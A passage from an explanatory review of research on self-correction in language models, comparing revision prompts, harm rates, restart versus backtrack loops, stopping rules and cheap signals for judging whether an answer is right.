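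CorrectBench also includes two models that Tie and colleagues class as reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-V3 gained on GPQA and AQUA with some methods, but elsewhere its accuracy changed little or fell. With Chain-of-Verification it lost 12.3 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. Tie and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a separate revision to fix. That is plausible, but QwQ-32B gained a lot on several datasets, from suspiciously low starting scores. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini appear only in the comparison of first answers, so the evidence that reasoning models benefit less from self-correction comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3.

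### Problems with answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks on which revision should work. Their clearest success was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model has to make a set of variables true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. Take this small formula:

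(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Suppose the model makes all three variables true. The first two clauses hold, but the third fails because y and z are both true. Making y false satisfies the third clause, and the other two still hold.

Finding an assignment that satisfies dozens of clauses can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. A wrong assignment always breaks at least one clause, which shows where to look for a repair. A careful check should not flag a correct assignment, because it breaks none. Checking also doesn't repeat the reasoning that produced the answer, so a mistake in the search won't necessarily recur in the check.

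Stav and colleagues tested five models on 234 such formulas. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which contains 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task, and text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert academic knowledge. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after revision, with the harm rate in brackets.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
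|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (6%) | 17.0 → 25.7 (24%) | 27.8 → 26.5 (35%) | 9.5 → 12.5 (63%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (0%) | 28.8 → 31.9 (24%) | 35.0 → 34.5 (38%) | 11.0 → 13.5 (77%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (0.5%) | 35.3 → 47.0 (7%) | 39.0 → 42.8 (8%) | 13.5 → 20.0 (63%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (0.7%) | 38.2 → 43.4 (25%) | 42.0 → 47.8 (23%) | 16.5 → 23.5 (52%) |
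| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (0%) | 80.9 → 82.3 (0.5%) | 84.0 → 85.1 (3%) | 34.2 → 35.4 (27%) |

Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of about 66 percent of the errors on satisfiability problems, where all five models improved by more than chance would explain. On the multiple-choice parts of BBEH and on Humanity's Last Exam, only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite improved by more than chance would explain.

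Stav and colleagues report that revision overturned right answers on at most 2.1 percent of all questions in satisfiability and up to 13.25 percent elsewhere. The harm rates in the table show a much starker contrast. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku lost 77 percent of its right answers. Its accuracy still rose because only 11 percent of its answers had been right. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that a second guess replaced. If its rates stayed the same, further passes would never raise its accuracy above about 14 percent.

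The prompts may account for part of these differences. The critic could report finding no errors on BBEH, but the prompt for Humanity's Last Exam asked it to identify flaws without offering that option, which may have raised the harm rate.

The revision prompt also encourages more reasoning than the first prompt on some tasks. For BBEH, the first prompt tells the model to act as a short-answer or multiple-choice "engine", and only the revision prompt says that it may think step by step. For satisfiability, only the revision prompt asks the model to go through the clauses one at a time. Following a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, Stav and colleagues checked their prompts for fairness, but they looked for new task information, not for extra encouragement to reason. A first prompt that asked the model to test its assignment clause by clause might achieve much of the gain in one call. Humanity's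 Last Exam is a fairer comparison because its first prompt already asks for step-by-step reasoning. The gains there ranged from 1.2 to 7 points.

To see which tasks benefit most, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Starting accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so it doesn't explain the pattern.

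The correlation with reasoning would also appear if the revision prompt helped mainly by getting the model to reason. This explains the correlation with verification less well, because the two ratings were nearly unrelated. Neither rating reliably predicts how much revision helps on an individual task. Revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles that the judges rated below average for ease of verification, but by only 3.1 points on bracket matching, which they rated easiest to verify. It lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which had low ratings on both measures.

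### Changing nearly every answer

Some tasks have no single right answer, such as giving clues in the word game Codenames. In the version Stav and colleagues used, the model sees three target words and three decoys and gives a one-word clue for the targets. In a separate call, the model guesses the targets from the clue, gaining a point for each target it picks and losing one for each decoy. In the revision step, the model reviews its clue and accepts or replaces it.

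Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7 percent of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A reviewer can object to almost any clue, because a link to three unrelated words is always a little strained. A model that replaces every clue it objects to discards good clues along with bad ones, and the new clues may be no better.

A high revision rate doesn't necessarily lower scores. Gemini Flash Lite replaced 85 percent of its clues, and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Claude Haiku changed only 2 percent of its guesses in Hangman. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. A developer can measure this rate without knowing any correct answers, but needs a scored test to find out whether the changes do harm.

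### What explains the disagreements?

The table sets the main results side by side. Where a row covers several models, it gives the range.

| Source | Task | Models | Revision prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | Find problems | −34.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo | Verify and explain | −0.5 |
| *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* | Six benchmarks | Four, up to GPT-4-Turbo | Find problems | −11.7 to +0.8 |
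| *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* | Six benchmarks | The same four | Neutral | +0.6 to +1.1 |
| Tie and colleagues | GSM8K | Nine, from 7B models to GPT-4o | Find problems | −9.9 to +14.3 |
| Stav and colleagues | Satisfiability | Five, up to Gemini Pro | Check every clause | +3.0 to +30.3 |
| Stav and colleagues | BBEH, multiple choice | The same five | Even-handed critique | −1.3 to +5.8 |
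| Stav and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | The same five | Identify flaws | +1.2 to +7.0 |

Many of the large losses are due to the prompts, while the results on satisfiability differ from the rest because of the type of task. Results also varied by task in Zhang's tests of 29 models, where revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

Differences in starting accuracy can explain why the same model improves in one study and gets worse in another. In Zhang's test, Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4 percent on GSM8K and improved greatly. In CorrectBench, it started at 81.6 percent and lost 9.9 points with RCI. Applying the recovery and harm rates from Zhang's test to that starting score predicts a loss of 9.1 points. The close match is partly luck, because the prompts differed and CorrectBench used few questions, but the rates predict both the gain in Zhang's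 test and the loss in CorrectBench.

The strength of the model explains much less. Liu and Meng's comparison, described earlier, gave mixed results for recent models. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests models on classifying astronomical images and data, also found mixed results. On a second pass, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected some answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 without extended thinking changed 30 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and gained only 2.9 points overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same cases right and wrong as before. However, the comparison used only about 35 cases. Longer revision doesn't reliably help weaker models either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that beyond some point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models.

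At least one disagreement remains unexplained. Three of these studies used the "find problems" prompt with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, and initial accuracy was between 75 and 78 percent in all three. Accuracy fell 37.7 points after one round in Huang and colleagues' test, fell 9.6 points in the reply to it, and rose 9.0 points in CorrectBench. Huang and colleagues used an earlier version of the model and a higher temperature than the reply did, and CorrectBench used about 100 questions instead of 1,221. Those differences could account for some of the spread, but they don't obviously explain why the same prompt halved accuracy in one experiment and improved it in another.

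## After a flag, should the loop restart, patch or backtrack, and when should it stop?

After an error flag, restarting without the failed attempt in the prompt usually works better than revising it, because models tend to repeat mistakes that appear in the prompt. Backtracking saves work, but it helps less when the first error comes before the point the loop returns to. A loop that reaches its limit without accepting an answer should normally return its first answer rather than its last.

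### What each action keeps

The actions differ mainly in the text that the next model call reads.

| Action | What the next call reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart | The problem | A false alarm throws away a right answer |
| Restart with advice | The problem and an opinion on what went wrong | Bad advice misleads the new attempt |
| Backtrack | The problem and the steps before the flagged one | An earlier error stays in those steps |
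| Patch | The problem, the whole attempt and the monitor's report | The controller has to solve the problem itself, and no monitor checks the result |

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes a model's self-revision as generating a new answer that depends on the old one. If that is right, choosing whether to restart, patch or backtrack mostly means choosing which text the new answer will depend on. Keeping the old attempt helps if the flag was a false alarm and hurts if the flag was correct.

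### Mistakes that stay in the prompt

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models hard problems, with and without a wrong solution in the prompt. They told the models to verify that solution before writing their own. One wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy over 60 competition problems from 51 to 18 percent. Stronger models lost much less accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 86 to 83 percent and Gemini 3 Pro from 96 to 94.

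Telling the models that the solution was wrong, and warning them not to copy its answer, didn't remove the effect. On the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues found that the models' arithmetic was closer in structure to the wrong solution than when they answered without seeing that solution, so the models reused parts of its approach despite the warning.

Some models recovered when they had found the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. Training it to start over after rejecting a solution raised its accuracy on problems from a 2024 competition from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, still below the 51.9 percent it reached with a clean prompt. A pipeline that restarts has an easier option than training, which is to leave the failed attempt out of the prompt. When the controller patches a solution instead, it writes the correction with the faulty solution in its prompt, which probably lowers its accuracy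 too.

Removing the old reasoning doesn't guarantee a right answer. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AhaPro* with rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They picked points where a model had flagged a conflict between its candidate answer and the clues. The model then either continued from its earlier reasoning or effectively restarted with advice, working from the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

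| Model | Wrong candidates tested | Kept the same wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | 60 | 56.7% | 6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | 60 | 25.0% | 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | 44 | 47.7% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed | 44 | 9.1% | 7 |

Without their old reasoning, the models replaced wrong answers far more often, but usually with other wrong answers. Even with three independent continuations from the clean prompt, Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer to only 16 of the 60 puzzles, and it selected that answer in only 10 of those. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors on a smaller set of puzzles where the candidate answer had been right. Restarting is therefore a worse choice when the monitor raises many false alarms.

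Repeated repair of the same attempt runs out of benefit quickly. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had older models fix their programs over several rounds and fitted this curve to the results:

effect of attempt t = initial effect × e^(−λt)

Most models lost 60 to 80 percent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Each attempt was about 63 percent as effective as the one before for Qwen2.5-Coder (decay rate λ = 0.46) and about 26 percent as effective for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33). Adnan and Kuhn propose clearing the conversation once effectiveness falls below a chosen threshold. But the decay alone doesn't show that the old conversation causes it, because the first attempts fix the easy bugs and the programs that remain may be hard to repair from any starting point.

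### Thought-ICS: returning to the last sound step

Backtracking is meant to keep the good part of an attempt and discard the rest. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtracking loop called Thought-ICS. The reasoner is prompted to write one observation, calculation or deduction at a time, and the program stores each as a numbered step. When the monitor flags the finished answer, the same model reads the steps and names the first faulty one. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the reasoner continues from the remaining steps. The cycle repeats until the monitor accepts an answer or the loop stops for another reason.

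One of the published traces involves unstable particles travelling to a detector. At a Lorentz factor of 20, which measures how much time slows for a fast particle, a third of them survive the trip. The question asks what factor would let two thirds survive. The reasoner set up the decay wrongly in step 6 and concluded in step 10 that the factor was about 40. The model blamed step 10, so the program kept steps 1 to 9, and the reasoner got the same wrong answer. This time the model blamed step 6. Starting again after step 5, the reasoner used exponential decay:

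factor = 20 × ln(3) / ln(3/2) ≈ 54

That was correct. The first backtrack failed because the real mistake was still in the prefix.

Samanta and colleagues tested the loop on eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. They first used an oracle label, so the loop revised only wrong answers. They report accuracy 20 to 40 percent higher than with ordinary chain of thought.

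Part of that gain came from the step-by-step format, before any correction. On the five benchmarks with published oracle results, average accuracy was 40.6 percent with ordinary chain of thought, 48.6 percent for the first answer written in steps, and 67.3 percent after the loop. The format therefore added about 8 points and the correction about 19. For GPT-OSS-20B, the format added more than the correction.

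With the oracle, a model can also raise its score on multiple-choice questions by guessing, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. Llama 3B rose from 22 to 63 percent on GPQA, but only from 5 to 12 percent on competition problems that require a numerical answer.

### Does it matter where the loop cuts?

Samanta and colleagues checked how well the models located their errors by having three stronger models name the first faulty step, using the earliest step named when they disagreed. This standard is rough, since all three agreed only 51 percent of the time. By this measure, Thought-ICS kept an error-free prefix in about 60 to 80 percent of cases, compared with only 30 to 45 percent when models had to quote the faulty passage from ordinary, unnumbered reasoning.

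A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed from an error-free prefix as from a faulty one, but the difference was only about 5 percentage points overall. These figures imply that a single attempt from an error-free prefix succeeded roughly 7 to 10 percent of the time. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of accurate cuts, because problems on which a model can find its error may be easier for it to solve.

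An empty prefix is always free of errors, so a fresh restart avoids this problem. The study lacks the most useful comparison, which would have been a version that writes in steps but always restarts from the beginning. Backtracking did save about 30 percent of the tokens that the loop would have written if it had regenerated each solution in full.

Backtracking only a short way may save less work than it seems to. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, took wrong solutions by two small models, kept the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and had the model continue. For most of these solutions, continuing from the first 20 percent was much less likely to succeed than starting over, and longer prefixes did worse. A loop should keep a prefix only if the reasoner is more likely to succeed from there than from the beginning, or nearly as likely with much less computation.

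Restarting from a well-chosen point can still work better than restarting from a random one. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a method that regenerates solutions from random points and added one regeneration per block of text, starting at a point chosen using the model's uncertainty. Accuracy rose by 0.51 to 10 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Their method used slightly more computation because of the extra regeneration, and the 10-point gain amounts to three problems out of 30.

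### Restarting long agent runs

Restarting an agent that changes files or databases requires undoing those changes as well as clearing the prompt. If the agent has deleted a file it needs, a new line of reasoning won't bring the file back. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves both the agent's conversation and its working files at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the system restores both and adds a note on what went wrong. The system can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a message already sent over the network.

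One study compared four strategies on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered list of tests. After every submission, the agent learned which test it had failed first. Agents that continued from where they were completed 62.2 percent of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7 percent with GPT-5.4 mini. With both models, agents that restarted from the original files with notes from earlier attempts completed more tasks than those that continued, and agents that rewound completed the most. Continuing also stopped producing gains earliest. A fourth strategy, which continued but had a safety model review each action first, did much worse with GPT-5.4.

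On long tasks, rewinding can save hours of sound work that a full restart would throw away. But the agent in this experiment could rely on hidden tests to detect its failures, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with only its own judgement would rewind and lose good work.

Other systems restart or backtrack without waiting for a failed result. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent that abandons an unproductive branch before the task fails and returns to an earlier state, keeping what it learned. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a search agent discards its whole run and starts again when the run exceeds a length limit. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that a coding agent became less active after a few hours, even though the software summarised old conversation to save space. Resetting the agent every hour, with a five-minute warning to update its notes, helped,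 although the paper presents this as practical experience, not a controlled test.

### When the monitor has no oracle

Without an oracle, Thought-ICS uses its own monitor to select which answers to revise. The monitor had a recall of 68.3 percent and a specificity of 66.9 percent. The loop made 10.9 percent of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed 6.2 percent of the initially wrong ones.

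Samanta and colleagues ran the monitor nine times per answer and tried three rules for combining the verdicts. The last column of the table gives the break-even starting accuracy, calculated from the two columns before it.

| When the loop revises | Recall | Specificity | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags an error | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
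| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Most of nine checks do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine checks do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

The looser rule flagged nearly every wrong answer but also most of the right ones. The strictest rule did not flag right answers but missed about two thirds of the errors. None of the rules moved the break-even point much, and all four points are well below the first answers' average accuracy of 52 percent.

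If the nine checks had made independent mistakes, a majority vote would have raised recall to about 88 percent and specificity to about 86 percent. Both barely changed, so the checks mostly agreed with one another, even when they were wrong. The monitor flagged about 5 percent of the right answers in all nine checks, and no voting rule based on those verdicts can accept these answers without giving up error detection altogether.

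The monitor also got worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, partly because of selection. Right answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop early, so those that remain are the ones the monitor tends to wrongly flag. Each further round risks flagging them again.

### How a run ends

A Thought-ICS run can end in three ways, and they have very different records.

| How the run ended | Right first answers broken | Wrong first answers fixed |
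|---|---|---|
| The monitor accepted the answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The monitor flagged an error but the model couldn't locate one | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached its limit | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Samanta and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and call the result "net lift". But one is a share of right answers and the other is a share of wrong answers, so the difference isn't a change in accuracy. For runs that end in acceptance, accuracy rises if fewer than about 72 percent of the first answers were right.

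If the loop can't locate an error, it stops without changing the answer, so this step can't break a right one. Any damage happened in earlier rounds, when the loop replaced a right answer after a false alarm. Stopping this way is a warning that the monitor's flags on this problem may have had no basis. Reaching the limit is a similar warning, because the monitor has by then rejected every attempt.

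The loop should keep the revised answer only if the monitor accepts it, and return the first answer if the model can't locate an error or the run reaches its limit. This gives up a few repairs but avoids replacing many more correct answers with wrong ones. At the measured rates, returning the first answer is better in runs where the model couldn't locate an error if more than about 4 percent of those first answers were right. For runs that reached the limit, the threshold is about 7 percent.

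The next table averages the published accuracy figures over all eight models and six benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 45.6% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 46.3% |
| Self-Refine | 46.6% |
| First answer written in steps | 52.2% |
| Thought-ICS, returning the last answer | 51.5% |
| Thought-ICS, returning the first answer after an unsuccessful run | 53.5% |

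The fallback turned a small average loss into a small gain. Most of the improvement over the other methods came from writing the first answer in steps, and the loop added only 1.3 points.

About nine tenths of the fallback's benefit came from the two GPT-OSS models. On AIME competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 61 percent with its first answers, 30 percent when the loop returned its last answers, and 63 percent with the fallback. The fallback made almost no difference for the four smallest models, and it can't prevent losses when the monitor accepts a wrong replacement.

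### Overshoot and oscillation

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) borrows its stopping rules from control theory, which engineers use to keep systems such as heaters or aircraft near a target. Here, *overshoot* means that a correction makes the answer worse, and *oscillation* means that the loop goes from one answer to another and back.

Their system gives each answer an error score between 0 and 1:

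score = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × logic failure

Disagreement is the share of five sampled answers that differ from the most common one. Doubt is 1 minus the model's lowest stated confidence in any step. Logic failure is 1 if the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a shop takes 20 percent off a price and then another 15 percent off the reduced price. The model added the two discounts and answered 35 percent. Three of the five samples agreed, the lowest confidence was 35 out of 100, and one step failed the logic check, so the score was 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.64. The controller regenerates everything from the faulty step onward when the score is above 0.7. At 0.64, it prompted the model to make a limited correction, and the model reached the right answer, 32 percent.

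The loop stops after three corrections, or sooner if the score changes by less than 0.05. If the latest answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but not the one in between, the loop returns the version with the lowest score. If a correction raises the score by more than 0.1, the loop restores the previous version.

On 440 reasoning tasks with GPT-4, CyberCorrect reached 79.8 percent accuracy, compared with 73.6 percent for Chain-of-Verification, the best of the other methods. Overshoot occurred in 8.2 percent of tasks, compared with 13.9 percent, and oscillation in 3.6 percent, compared with 8.4 percent. Removing the rule that restores earlier versions lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and raised overshoot to 15.6 percent.

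The accuracy figures are more informative than the overshoot figures. Wu and colleagues count an overshoot whenever their own error score rises by more than 0.1, even if no right answer became wrong, so a rule that reverses rises in that score is almost certain to reduce the count. Thought-ICS's figures for broken answers are based on the answer key.

A steady score doesn't prove that the answer is right either. If the score stays at 0.8 for two rounds, CyberCorrect stops and returns an answer that its detector rates as badly wrong. Oscillation is easier to interpret because it shows that the last correction undid the one before. A loop can detect it by comparing final answers.

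### Stopping before there is an answer

A controller can also act while the reasoner is still working. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read another model's reasoning after each paragraph and choose whether to let it continue, ask for more concise reasoning, tell it to skip to the necessary steps, or have it conclude and answer. The controller can't delete anything, so a mistake stays in the context whichever action it chooses.

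In training, a right answer earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than other right answers to the same problem. A wrong answer earned −1 at any length. The controller therefore had no incentive to shorten the reasoning if that made the answer wrong.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reasoner, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 59.0 percent, while generated text fell by 47.3 percent. The controller also worked with models it hadn't trained with. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0 to 74.1 percent with 53.7 percent less text, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept almost the same accuracy with 45.6 percent less text.

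After training, the controller usually let the reasoner continue. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, it chose to continue 65.8 percent of the time and to stop 15.0 percent of the time. On the hardest, it continued 77.2 percent of the time and stopped 5.0 percent. Before training, it chose to continue only 0.6 percent of the time on the hardest problems.

Larger models without this training can be poor judges of when another model should stop. Wen and colleagues gave the same four actions to five recent general-purpose models, and all five lowered the 7-billion-parameter reasoner's accuracy on MATH-500. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 percent. Several controllers cut the reasoning too short on hard problems. On GPQA, however, four of the five raised accuracy, possibly because the uncontrolled reasoner had been rambling or failing to finish.

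### A stopping rule on a five-attempt trace

A simple rule based on the Thought-ICS results needs only the monitor's report and a count of attempts:

1. If the monitor accepts an attempt, return it.
2. If the monitor flags an error but can't name a faulty step, return the first answer.
3. If the monitor flags the fifth attempt, return the first answer.
4. Otherwise, go back to the step before the faulty one and try again.

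The correct answer to the earlier problem about the gardener's trees is 9. In every attempt below, step 1 finds that the path has 8 gaps, and step 2 calculates the number of trees from that.

| Attempt | Answer | Monitor's report | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Step 2 adds a tree without justification | Keeps step 1 and tries again |
| 2 | 8 | Step 2 counts gaps, not trees | Keeps step 1 and tries again |
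| 3 | 10 | Step 2 adds one tree too many | Keeps step 1 and tries again |
| 4 | 9 | Step 2 adds a tree without justification | Keeps step 1 and tries again |
| 5 | 8 | Step 2 counts gaps, not trees | Stops and returns the first answer, 9 |

A loop that returned its last attempt would answer 8. CyberCorrect's oscillation test wouldn't have stopped this run early, because it compares each answer only with the two before it, and these answers repeat every three attempts. Comparing each answer with all the earlier ones would have detected the repetition at attempt 4 and avoided one more round. The loop should still return the first answer in that case, since nothing in the monitor's reports distinguishes 9 from the others.

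The rule fails if the first answer is 8 and the monitor then rejects every 9. Suppose 20 of 100 runs that reach the limit began with a right answer. At the rates measured for Thought-ICS, returning the last attempt would give about 9 right answers (5 that stayed right and 4 that the loop corrected), compared with 20 from returning the first.

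## Which signals can a loop use without another model call?

Once a loop has an answer, the program can look for evidence of whether it is right in the record of the run, the text of the answer and, if available, the probability of each token and the network's internal activations. Reading these signals takes very little computation compared with another model call. The best of them separate right answers from wrong ones well on open-ended mathematics, but most work less well on other tasks. Even when a signal correctly predicts that an answer is wrong, revising the answer may not help.

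A *gate* is a rule that uses such signals to decide whether to run a revision. Which signals it can use depends on the developer's access to the model.

| What the program reads | Who can read it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own trace | Anyone whose loop has finished at least one pass | Counting |
| The text of the answer | Anyone | Counting and parsing |
| Token probabilities | Users of software or services that return them | A little arithmetic per token |
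| Internal activations | Anyone who runs the model's weights | A small classifier, trained on labelled answers |

When Zhuang and colleagues rebuilt a competing method, they could not get token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash's interface. GPT-4o-mini's interface returned token probabilities but gave no access to the model's internal layers.

### The loop's own trace

The program in Metacognitive Consolidation sets quality tags by fixed rules, based on how many attempts, error flags and restarts a run had and how it ended. In the table, a run "finishes" if the controller accepts or patches an answer.

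| Tag | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Finished on the first attempt | Finished later | Reached the limit |
| Reasoner | Finished within two attempts | Any other run | Reached the limit, with more than half the attempts flagged |
| Monitor | Finished, with no flag on the last attempt | Reached the limit | Finished, with a flag on the last attempt |
| Controller | Finished within three attempts | Any other run | Reached the limit, with restarts on more than half the attempts |

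With a limit of three attempts, the controller's tag adds nothing. Every run that finishes does so within three attempts, and a run that reaches the limit consists entirely of restarts.

The task tag predicts accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues pooled six runs through MATH-500, three with GPT-4o-mini and three with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Answers were right 95.95 percent of the time when the loop finished on the first attempt and 38.82 percent of the time when it never converged. The rank correlation between the tag and correctness was 0.44.

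The breakdown by difficulty gives a rough estimate of how well the tag would detect errors. About 2,570 of the 3,000 answers came on the first attempt, and about 104 of those were wrong. Of the other 430 or so, about 168 were wrong. Flagging every answer that took more than one attempt would therefore catch about 62 percent of the errors and wrongly flag about 10 percent of the right answers. Pooling two models may make the tag look more accurate than it is, since Gemini was right more often and probably also finished on the first attempt more often. But the tag does more than pick out easy problems, because on the hardest level of MATH-500, about 94 percent of first-attempt answers were right, compared with a little over a third of the rest.

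Another tag, task outcome, depends on the answer key, so a deployed loop can't use it. The other tags need no answer key, but they reward agreement between the roles rather than accuracy. A monitor gets the best tag when it accepts a wrong answer. If it catches a real error and the controller then patches the answer, it gets the worst tag, because the run ends with its last attempt flagged.

In the earlier false alarm about the gardener's trees, the monitor flagged the right answer, 9, and then accepted 8 after a restart. Under these rules, the reasoner, the monitor and the controller would all still get their best tag and the task would get its middle one, so only checking the answer key would reveal the failure.

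A restart also lets the program compare two answers, but matching answers can both be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open models answer 1,171 problems eight times each. When Qwen3-8B used extended reasoning and got a GPQA question wrong more than once, two of its wrong answers matched 77 percent of the time. With extended reasoning turned off, the rate was 65 percent for the same model. On MATH-500, where the model doesn't choose among four options, the rates were 51 percent with extended reasoning and 38 percent without it.

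Suppose a model is right on half its tries at a question, and two wrong answers match 77 percent of the time. Two tries are then both right with probability 0.25, and give the same wrong answer with probability 0.25 × 0.77. When two tries agree, they are right about 56 percent of the time, hardly better than a single try. Althoubi's samples were independent, so this estimate applies to a restart without advice. Advice from the controller could make the answers match more or less often.

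### The text of the answer

One signal is that the program can't find an answer in the response. The usual scoring counts such a response as wrong, so this signal raises no false alarms, but it misses nearly all errors. When Zhang rechecked the individual records for two models on GSM8K, such first responses made up 18 of OLMo-3-7B's 786 errors and 2 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's 99.

Length applies to far more cases. Althoubi measured how well length and 11 other signals predict correctness using AUC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. On open-ended mathematics, length had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.97, since harder problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.80.

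On MATH-500, the highest AUC for length came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no training in extended reasoning. This conflicts with a 2026 study by Devic and colleagues, cited by Althoubi, that credited the usefulness of length to such training. Althoubi attributes the difference to the study's use of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where answer length varies little. In all eight models, the AUC for length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other benchmarks than on MATH-500, so a cutoff chosen on one kind of problem may fail on another.

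Multiple-choice questions limit every signal, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share of questions it knows is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and the highest possible AUC is

K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6 percent of GPQA's four-option questions correctly. By this formula, it answered only 18 percent of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were guesses. In that case, no signal from the model's own output could have an AUC above 0.735. An AUC of 0.7 would therefore be close to the limit on GPQA, although it would be mediocre on open-ended mathematics.

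A program can detect exact repetition in a model's output by comparing passages. A model stuck repeating itself usually writes until it reaches its token limit, but reaching the limit isn't enough to show that the answer is wrong. In Zhang's GSM8K run with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 650 of 1,319 first attempts used up their 1,024 reasoning tokens before finishing, and a second prompt then asked for the answer. The model made 99 errors in total, so at least 551 of those 650 answers were right.

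For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", was mostly a measure of answer length, because long answers contain more of every common word. The count had an AUC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, once Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict.

### Keyword density in Meta-R1

A density, the count divided by the number of tokens, partly avoids this problem. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, used one to decide when to check a model's reasoning while it is still being written. Their program splits the reasoning into chunks of five paragraphs and computes, for each chunk,

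density = number of listed keywords / number of tokens

One list contains words and symbols such as "let", "therefore" and "=", which indicate mathematical work, where a factual error might occur. The other contains words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which indicate doubt or a change of approach. The program triggers a check if the density passes 0.006 for the first list or 0.003 for the second, or if more than five chunks have gone by without a check.

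A 500-token chunk triggers a check if it contains at least four equals signs or two uses of "but". These thresholds are low enough that most chunks of ordinary mathematics probably trigger a check, whether or not they contain an error.

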